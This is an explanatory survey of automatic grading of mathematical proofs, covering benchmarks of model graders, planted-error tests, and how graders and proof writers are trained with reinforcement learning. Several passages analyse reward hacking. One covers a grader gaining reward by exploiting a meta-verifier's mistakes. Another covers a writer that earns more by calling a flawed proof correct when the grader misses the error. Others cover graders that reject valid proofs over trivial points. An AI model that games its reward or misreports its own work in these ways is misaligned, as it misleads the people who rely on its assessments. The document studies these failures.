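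ProofAutoGrader has particular trouble with proofs of intermediate quality. *Hyperagents* (2026) compared it with a grader produced by the paper's system, which improves its own code. Of the proofs that experts rated almost correct, ProofAutoGrader called 98 correct and 27 incorrect, while the new grader called only 70 correct. The new grader's overall accuracy was 4 points higher, but it recognized fewer of the fully correct proofs.

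### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* tested graders on 272 problems from ten university subjects, including differential equations and graph theory. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled any disagreement. Seven models then marked the proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had also written some of the proofs.

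A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts'. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed, which raised its pass rate by 12.8 percentage points, and failed 12.3% of those that experts had passed, which lowered it by 8.3 points. Because these errors largely cancelled out, its pass rate matched the experts' much better than its individual verdicts did.

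The graders' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, or about 2.5 points on the olympiad scale, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. *QEDBENCH* suggests that experts in this subject accept standard steps without a written derivation, while the grading models require one. Averaging over many proofs does not remove this bias, so a model that writes mostly about combinatorics could look better than an equally good one that writes mostly about complex analysis.

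Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The study found almost no tendency for graders to favour proofs by models from the same company.

*QEDBENCH* also compared two marking standards. The expert standard allows steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course standard penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert standard and 0.67 under the course standard. The paper concludes that detailed instructions have little influence on the model. However, this test cannot settle whether that is true, because the experts marked only by the expert standard, and a model that followed the course standard perfectly should have disagreed with them more.

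### Leniency, missed errors and invented errors

An automatic grader may give a bad proof a high mark because it missed the error, or because it identified the faulty step but penalized it too lightly, as ProofGrader did when it treated false claims as true but unjustified. Only the second failure is leniency in the strict sense, but the leniency rate in *QEDBENCH* includes both. A grader may also report a nonexistent error and reject a valid proof.

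Stricter instructions may correct leniency, but they cannot make a model detect an error it does not understand, and they may lead it to reject more valid proofs. Distinguishing leniency from a lack of understanding requires reading the grader's reasons as well as its marks.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, did this for 888 model-written proofs from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts identified the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from those that a small correction could fix. Each grader had to give both a verdict and its reasons, and another model compared the reasons with the experts' analysis. That model's comparisons agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table shows four of the eleven graders:

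| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. A pass/fail comparison would still count these rejections as correct, even if, for example, GPT-5.5 had flagged a harmless detail and missed the fatal error.

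Most of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed were reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims. Another 22% were structural, such as incomplete arguments. GPT-5.5 made few structural errors in its own proofs, so a model that rarely makes a type of error when writing can still miss it when grading.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness about conventional omissions, unusual but equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation. So in this test, the grader mostly invented errors by exaggerating the importance of something that was actually in the proof or missing from it.

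These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated automatic checks had disagreed and discarded those that were obviously right or wrong.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found the same two weaknesses in a smaller test of 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. When GPT-5.4 read each proof as a whole, it missed the flaws in the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A system that checked every step strictly found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. One rejected proof divided by matrix entries that could be zero under the stated conditions, a step the human expert had accepted because those entries are positive in typical applications.

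Models can also be too strict when marking students' work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but the model agreed with the graduate assistants only 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error, whereas the model's disagreements with them often involved a real error that it treated as more serious than they did. The model also penalized students for skipping steps that the course didn't require.

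Graders may identify different faults even when their overall acceptance rates are similar. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graduate-level graph theory, a model grader accepted 82% of GPT-5's answers and human experts accepted 81%. Across the models tested, however, the grader's kappa with each of two experts was only 0.48 to 0.64. On one topic, the experts classified the main fault as invented facts, while the grader classified it as a wrong algorithm.

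### Planted errors

Researchers depend on experts to find the errors in proofs written by models. Ospanov and colleagues (October 2026) avoided this by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. They chose a target mark, matched parts of the solution to items in the marking scheme and added errors that should reduce the score to that mark. Typical errors were imprecise notation and using a lemma without justification. Errors in fundamental steps lost more points, because later parts of the proof depend on those steps.

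None of the 20 models the study tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The experts' kappa was 0.76, while every model's was below 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Some researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for automated scoring in education. Three of the four models examined most closely were much too generous. In single runs with MathArena's prompt, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave an average of 2.2 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

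MABGrader, the study's own method, tries to correct such errors without retraining the model. For each of the eight possible marks, the model writes an argument that the proof deserves that mark. The same model then rates each argument for fairness from 1 to 5. Its ratings vary between trials, so the program has to choose which arguments to rate again.

This resembles a gambler's problem with several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose average payouts are unknown. The gambler wants to return to the machine that has paid best so far, but another machine may only have had bad luck. MABGrader first tries every mark once. At each later round t, it chooses the mark g with the highest value of

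average reward of g + c√(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has already tried g. The reward is the fairness rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 5 becomes 1 and a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. The second term is a bonus for marks with few trials, and c controls its size. In the main experiments, c was 0.25 and there were 16 rounds.

For example, suppose that in the first eight rounds the argument for a mark of 5 gets a reward of 1, the argument for 4 gets 0.75, and the others get 0.5 or less. All eight bonuses are equal in round 9, so the program tries 5 again. If the reward is now 0.5, the average for 5 falls to 0.75, level with 4. In round 10, the bonus is 0.38 for 5, which has had two trials, and 0.54 for 4, which has had one. The totals are 1.13 for 5 and 1.29 for 4, so the program tries 4 next, and marks with weak arguments get few further trials.

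The table compares MABGrader's kappa with that of a majority vote over 16 ordinary runs, using Ma and colleagues' prompt:

| Model | Majority vote | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

MABGrader helped the three generous models but did not change DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa. Having to argue for low marks may make a generous model look for faults. But removing the bias was not enough to make individual marks accurate, as Kimi's kappa remained low even though its bias fell from +2.2 to +0.2. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which rarely exist outside competitions.

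Planted errors may also differ from those models make. Kong and colleagues found that 44% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs went wrong in their basic strategy, for example by misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing. A correct solution with a few planted errors mostly tests whether a grader can find local faults. The exact ranking of the models is also uncertain, because it is based on only 48 solutions to six problems.

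### Results from the second half of 2026

Automatic grades match expert grades most closely on pass/fail verdicts for olympiad proofs. The three cheap models that Grayzel tested (August 2026) had kappas of 0.60 to 0.72 on IMO-GradingBench and 0.61 to 0.73 on ProofBench. In the Open Proof Corpus, expert judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them marked, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80 if those proofs had the same pass rate as the rest. The automatic graders were therefore somewhat less reliable than a second expert, although the proofs in the three datasets differ.

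Ospanov and colleagues' results show that finer marks remain harder to assign, and finding errors in university-level proofs also remains harder. Newer models than those tested may already do better. But scores can also vary by several points when the model stays the same. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same 200 proofs, its agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 83% to 88%.

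Some of the remaining disagreements may not be errors by the automatic graders. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 40 of the proofs on which the cheap models' unanimous verdict differed from the human's. Without seeing either verdict, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human on 22 proofs and with the cheap models on 18. Another model's opinion does not show which verdict was right, but in its explanations GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument and based its decision on one technical question, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

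## Training a model to check proofs

Besides improving the prompt and marking scheme, developers can train the grading model itself on proofs whose correct scores they already have. Getting enough of these scores is difficult because each one normally takes an expert's time. DeepSeek published a detailed solution in November 2025, and several groups have since tried cheaper or stricter ones.

### Learning from expert scores

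To train their grader, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They prioritized olympiads, selection tests for national teams and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model with no special training in proofs wrote the solutions. Its first attempts were short and often wrong, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the solutions as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).

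The grader receives the problem, the proof and these general rules, but no reference solution or marking scheme. It can therefore also grade proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. Under one unusually strict rule, a solution that cites a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result.

Training works by reinforcement learning, except that the model's attempts are now gradings instead of proofs. For each proof, the model writes an analysis and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is

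R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

For example, if the expert gave a proof 0, the model gets a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. A response in the wrong format also gets a reward of 0.

This formula can favour the middle score when the grader is unsure. Suppose an expert would give a certain kind of proof 0 with probability 40%, 0.5 with probability 20% and 1 with probability 40%. The grader would earn 0.5 on average by answering 0 or 1, and 0.6 by answering 0.5. A score of 0.5 from such a grader may therefore mean that the proof has minor errors, or only that the grader is unsure whether the proof is correct.

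### Right scores for invented reasons

The score reward does not depend on the analysis. For example, an expert would give 0 to the invalid proof about √2 that relies on the false rule "if n divides a², then n divides a". A grader might also give it 0, but write in its analysis that the proof never assumes that a and b have no common factor, although the first line does. The reward would still be 1, and training would reinforce the false criticism along with the correct score. Anyone who used the analysis to repair the proof would change the wrong line.

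Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to read the grader's analysis and check whether the errors it reports exist. Experts scored a set of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their scores under these rules:

- An analysis earns 0 if all the errors it reports are spurious, and 0.5 if only some are.
- If all the reported errors are real, or if the analysis reports none, it earns 1. This drops to 0.5 if the analysis misstates something or gives a score that doesn't fit the errors it found.

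The grader's reward then became a product:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 for a response in the right format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The complaint about common factors would now earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

With this reward, the average quality of the grader's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores did not change.

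Even the improvement in the explanations is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier measured it and the grader was trained to score well with that same model. Part of the gain may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes. The meta-verifier's rules also count an analysis that finds no errors as reasonable, even when the proof has an obvious flaw. Only the score reward penalizes missed errors, and it needs a correct label for the proof.

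### Labelling proofs without experts

As proof writers improve, their mistakes become subtler and experts take longer to find them. To save time, Shao and colleagues gave the experts several of the grader's analyses for each proof, so that they could review suspected errors instead of searching from scratch. Reviewing suspected errors is also what the meta-verifier does, and this led to a fully automatic procedure:

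1. The grader reads the proof n times independently and gives an analysis and a score each time.
2. For each reading that scores the proof below 1, the meta-verifier checks the analysis m times. If a majority of the checks support it, the reading is confirmed.
3. If at least k of the readings with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reading that reports an error is confirmed, the label is 1.
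5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. With n = 5, m = 3 and k = 2, the readings of one proof might look like this:

| Reading | Score | Supporting checks | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None needed | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 of 3 | No |
| 5 | 1 | None needed | – |

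The lowest score is 0, but only one of the two readings that gave it is confirmed, so the proof can't be labelled 0. It can't be labelled 1 either, because two readings found confirmed errors. The case is unresolved. One more supporting check for reading 4 would have made the label 0. If the checks had rejected readings 2, 3 and 4, the label would have been 1.

Repeated readings help because a single reading often misses an error. Suppose each reading independently has a 40% chance of finding a fatal error, and the checks always confirm the error. With eight readings and k = 2, the proof gets the correct label 89% of the time, stays unresolved 9% of the time, and is wrongly labelled 1 the remaining 2% of the time.

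In practice, the readings are not independent. If the grader always misses a certain kind of error, all eight readings will pass a proof whose only error is of that kind, and the procedure will label the proof correct. Training on that label then teaches the grader to accept such errors.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks but give no figure. Since no experts were labelling proofs in those rounds, they presumably discarded the unresolved cases.

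The discarded proofs are mostly those on which the readings conflict, either because an error is hard to see or because a step is judged routine in one reading and a gap in another. The grader therefore trains on few such proofs, and a test set built the same way would overstate its accuracy.

### Labels from unanimous models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, used automatic labels from the start and had human experts audit them. They took problems from olympiads, the Putnam competition and Chinese college entrance exams, along with some students' written solutions. Four language models used this material to produce varied proofs. They rephrased known proofs, wrote new ones, reworded existing ones without changing their content, and filled in key steps that the researchers had hidden. Filling in hidden steps produced the subtlest and most human-like errors.

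Three models then judged each proof, one of them three times, giving five verdicts. The researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. They grouped the proofs by source, writing method and writing model, and had people check samples from each group in three batches. A group stayed in the training set only if the people agreed with the automatic labels at least 75% of the time in the first batch, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. This took about 100 hours and left 20,904 labelled proofs in 28 groups.

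The audit limits the number of wrong labels but does not eliminate them. Each group had at least 30 human checks. If people agreed with 27 out of 30 labels, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 74% to 98%. The training data also leave out the proofs on which the models disagreed, as in DeepSeek's procedure.

The grader's reward depends on a true-or-false verdict, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Confused or repetitive reasoning was therefore rewarded whenever it ended in the right verdict, and after long training the model sometimes collapsed into incoherent text. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues had another model check the grader's reasoning for repeated words, loops, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions. A flagged response counted as a failure even if its verdict was correct. The filter flagged 0.6% to 2% of responses in one stretch of training.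 Because it checks fluency and not mathematics, a well-written analysis that reports a nonexistent error can still earn the full reward.

The length of the reasoning caused another problem. When every response had equal weight in training, each word of a short response counted for more, and the grader began to reach verdicts too hastily. Weighting every word equally instead made long responses dominate, and the grader became indecisive. The solution was to combine the two rules, with 60% of the weight following the first and 40% the second. For one response of 100 words and another of 900, the first rule gives each half the weight, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the combination gives them 34% and 66%.

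The table shows how often the graders' verdicts matched those of human experts, in percent. "8B" and "32B" stand for 8 and 32 billion parameters:

| Grader | Proof-RM's own test | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| 8B, after training | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| 32B, before training | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| 32B, after training | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74.5 | 82.7 |

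On Proof-RM's own test, the 32B grader was 8 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models that labelled its training data. A trained grader can therefore outperform a model that it learned from. Requiring all five verdicts to agree probably removed many of the mistakes that each model made alone. Experts labelled every proof in the test, including those on which the models had disagreed, so the result does not come from testing on easy cases.

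Gemini scored slightly higher than the 32B grader on the Open Proof Corpus, which other researchers built with different methods, so part of the grader's advantage on its own test probably came from training on similar types of proof. The grader also scored well below the 89.3% that Dekoninck and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on proofs from the corpus.

### Training on the difficult cases

Kong and colleagues, whose tests of eleven graders appear in the previous section, also trained a grader. As in their tests, they selected proofs on which repeated automatic readings disagreed, rather than discarding them as unresolved. Experts annotated about 2,000 of these proofs. The reward came from the model that had compared graders' reasons with the experts' in the tests. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this model was given the errors the experts had found, so it could also penalize missed errors.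 The drawback is that experts must analyse the faulty proofs first.

Kong and colleagues measured the effect of each change on 94 held-out proofs. From the third row to the sixth, each version adds something to the one before:

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
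| More expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight readings, all of which must pass | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 at highest effort, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier had not done. But the 4.8-point gain in rejecting invalid proofs is fewer than five of the 94 proofs, so it could be due to chance.

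The mix of valid and invalid proofs had a much larger effect. Most of the additional expert-annotated proofs were invalid, and training on them made the grader reject more proofs of both kinds. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggested corrections. After they added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted to the training data, the share of valid proofs that the grader accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%. A trained grader's strictness thus depends on the proportion of invalid proofs in its training data as well as on any mathematical standard.

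The final step in the table shows how similar repeated readings are. If the eight readings had been independent and every proof equally hard to judge, requiring all eight to pass would have cut the acceptance of valid proofs from 81.4% to about 19% and caught nearly every invalid proof. Instead, the acceptance of valid proofs fell by only 2 points and the detection of invalid proofs rose by only 8, so when the grader accepted an invalid proof once, it usually accepted it every time. DeepSeek's automatic labels, which also depend on repeated readings by one model, probably have the same weakness.

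The finished grader was much better balanced than GPT-5.5 on these proofs. However, its training data contained other proofs of problems from the same collection, so the result is good evidence that the grader can handle new proofs but weaker evidence that it can handle new problems.

### Planted errors

Another way to get labelled proofs is to insert errors into correct ones, since whoever inserts an error knows where it is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by a model, then used the programs to train other models to find errors.

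Ospanov and colleagues automated the planting of errors in proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 received a correct solution, its marking scheme and a target for each part of the mark, and added errors intended to bring the marks to those targets. It then criticized and revised its own work for up to five rounds, stopping early if it accepted the result twice in a row. In a check of 50 such solutions, the intended mark matched the experts' mark exactly in 67% of cases and was within one point in 83%.

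The researchers then trained two models from the Chinese company Alibaba to imitate the marks and explanations. The table shows their agreement with the correct marks, measured by kappa:

| Model | With reference solution and scheme | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 0.36 | −0.11 |
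| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 0.47 | 0.06 |

With the documents, the smaller model improved greatly, mainly because it became less generous. Its bias fell from +3.2 points to +0.3. Without them, both models still agreed with the correct marks hardly better than chance. The training seems to have taught them to compare a proof with a known solution and apply a scheme, but not to find errors on their own. The training data came from the same competitions as the test, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

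If only the grader is trained, the planted errors don't get harder as it improves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) also trains the model that plants the errors. That model rewrites a correct step and receives +1 if the rewritten step is wrong and the grader accepts it, 0 if the grader catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The grader receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The two models take turns training, so the errors become harder to spot as the grader gets better.

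When the resulting grader guided other models in solving problems, their accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing grader. The problems had final answers, and the method may not carry over to proofs. During training, a program decided whether a rewritten step was wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. This comparison could misjudge steps in a prose proof, where a valid step can look very different from the reference and changing a single word can make a step invalid.

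### Scoring every step with help from Lean

Training a grader to score each step requires a label for each step. The best-known collection, from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains about 800,000 human labels for short solutions that lead to a final answer. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of prose proofs without people. They had Claude models write each proof as a series of numbered sentences and pair every sentence with a step in Lean, the proof assistant. They hid Lean's responses from the models, which would otherwise have corrected the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect.

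Lean then checked the formal steps in order. If a step failed, another model judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean code, and the researchers removed proofs where only the code was wrong. In the remaining proofs, sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and the trained grader takes only the prose as input.

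For a proof that contains an error, the grader's reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the fraction of correct steps that the grader labels correct, R_i is the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Take a proof with six steps whose first error is in step 5:

| Steps labelled incorrect | R_c | R_i | V | Reward |
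|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |
| Only 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two fractions keeps the grader from earning much by giving every step the same label. For a fully correct proof, the grader loses the entire step part of the reward if it marks even one step as incorrect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these labels and trained a copy of it on the human labels for the same number of updates. The table gives their scores in percent. Each test uses its own measure, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

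| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: all steps labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify: verdict on the whole proof | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench: fully correct or not | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench: finding the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench: errors in short solutions | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training on Lean's labels worked better than training on human labels on four of the five tests. The human labels were for short solutions rather than proofs, so the comparison does not show that Lean's labels are better. Training on proofs may itself explain much of the difference. A third copy, trained on final answers, became much better at solving problems but no better at grading.

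The grader's practical benefit in best-of-n selection was small. When it chose one of 16 olympiad proofs, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Large commercial models with no special training are still better at judging whole proofs. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench.

The labels contain many mistakes. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions and 30 labelled as invalid bounds in inequalities, and found 13 in each group to be correct and justified. These two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs. Most of the correct steps had failed in Lean for formal reasons that the sorting model misclassified as mathematical errors.

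Lean's labels can also be stricter than a human reader's. ProcessBench, the one test on which the human labels worked better, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The Lean-based data counts even a true statement as an error if the proof has not justified it adequately. A grader trained on one standard will misgrade some proofs under the other, even if it reads every step correctly.

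## Using grades as a training reward and to select proofs

Developers use a grader's scores to improve proofs in two ways. They can train the proof-writing model with the score as a reward, so that it writes better proofs on average, or they can leave the model unchanged and use the scores to choose which of its attempts to keep. The strongest systems with published methods do both.

### How a score changes the proof writer

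A language model writes a proof one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities towards proofs that scored well, so the training program needs a standard for what counts as a good score. This standard should depend on the problem, because a score of 0.5 is good on a problem that the model nearly always fails but poor on one that it usually solves.

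Some methods train a second model to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt, and use the prediction as the standard. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that such predictions are difficult when the only score comes at the end. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, needs no prediction. The writer produces a group of proofs of the same statement, and the program converts each score into an advantage:

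advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a grader gives four proofs the scores 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41:

| Proof | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| C | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |

Training makes the tokens of A more probable, those of B slightly more probable, and those of C and D less probable. Every token in a proof gets the same advantage, so a correct lemma in C becomes less probable along with the error that ruined the proof. If the other three proofs had all scored 1, B would have an advantage of −1.73 with the same score, and training would make its tokens less probable.

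A bias that is the same for every proof cancels out when the program subtracts the mean, but an error in a single score does not. If the grader overlooks the error in C and gives it 1, the four advantages become +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. Training then reinforces the invalid proof C as strongly as the valid proof A. It also discourages B, although the grader scored B correctly.

If all the proofs in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the proof-writing model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore prefer problems of medium difficulty. To train its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, NVIDIA used 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). Partial credit also helps because it makes identical scores less common.

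### Rewarding the writer for judging its own proof

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward for the proof writer comes from the trained grader that the previous section describes. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the writer's assessment part of its reward. The prompt contains the grading rules, and the writer has to follow its proof with an analysis and a score of its own, s′. If the grader gives the proof a score of s, the reward is

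R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

R_format, R_score and R_meta work as they do in the grader's training, except that R_score now measures how close the writer's own score is to the grader's. If the format is right and the analysis gets full marks, there are four main cases:

| Proof | Writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
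| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A writer that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward if it admits this. But a correct proof gets at least 0.76 however the writer assesses it, so giving up early is a poor strategy. The best strategy is to find and repair errors until none remain. Repairing a fatal error that the writer has already found raises the reward from 0.24 to 1.

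However, the writer earns more on average by calling a proof correct whenever it thinks the proof is more likely to be correct than not. If it thinks the proof has a 60% chance of being correct, calling it correct earns an average of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 from the second term, while calling it wrong earns 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096.

"Correct" in the table also means only that the grader gave the proof a score of 1, so the reward favors honesty only about errors that the grader can detect. If the grader misses a fatal error, a writer that reports the error and scores its own proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that calls the proof correct receives 1.

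Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's reward but left out the self-assessment and gave the proof's score a weight of 1. On 30 development problems, a search with the trained model earned 180 of 210 points, compared with 162 for the original Nemotron. A jury of three models from other companies awarded the points. Each version of Nemotron also checked and revised its own proofs during the search, so the gain may come partly from better checking.

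### Refining a proof with 64 checks

Since DeepSeekMath-V2's final writer can also grade, Shao and colleagues used it for both jobs in a long search on each competition problem:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 gradings.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report an error.
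3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof that tries to deal with the criticism. The new proofs join the pool.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until a proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof of each problem:

| Competition | Problems solved completely | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
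| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 points on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, it usually identified the real errors in its own proof, so its checks were useful for detecting failures.

These results measure the whole search rather than the training alone. Shao and colleagues also tested the writer with a single attempt per problem, and it did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects. But their own grader marked those proofs, and only DeepSeek's writer had been trained to score well with it, so the expert marks are better evidence.

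### A small writer and a fast grader

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters. In QED-Nano, published in April 2026, Qu and colleagues tested how much of DeepSeekMath-V2's ability a model with 4 billion parameters could acquire. They first trained the small model to imitate about 4,300 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. They then applied GRPO on the problems for which Gemini 3 Pro had written marking schemes, leaving out those the small model never solved or already solved at least 70% of the time.

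Each step of GRPO used 64 problems with 16 proofs apiece, so the grader had to mark 1,024 proofs before the writer could learn from them. Because a slow grader would have delayed training, Qu and colleagues looked for the fastest model that was accurate enough. To measure accuracy in a way that suits GRPO, they subtracted each problem's average mark from the marks for its proofs, did the same with the reference marks, and compared the results. If the reference marks for three proofs are 7, 3 and 2, and a grader gives 5, 1 and 0, the differences from the average are +3, −1 and −2 in both cases, so the grader's error is 0 even though every mark is two points too low.

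The team used this measure to compare five published grading prompts on 438 proofs that people had marked. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI:

| Prompt | Average error, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt from Ma and colleagues | 1.21 |
| Prompt from a system that solved the 2025 olympiad problems | 1.36 |
| Flexible prompt from Ma and colleagues | 1.43 |
| Simple prompt | 1.56 |
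| Open Proof Corpus prompt | 1.57 |

The strict prompt worked best, although strict instructions made the larger models in Ma and colleagues' tests worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. A small model may need strict instructions more.

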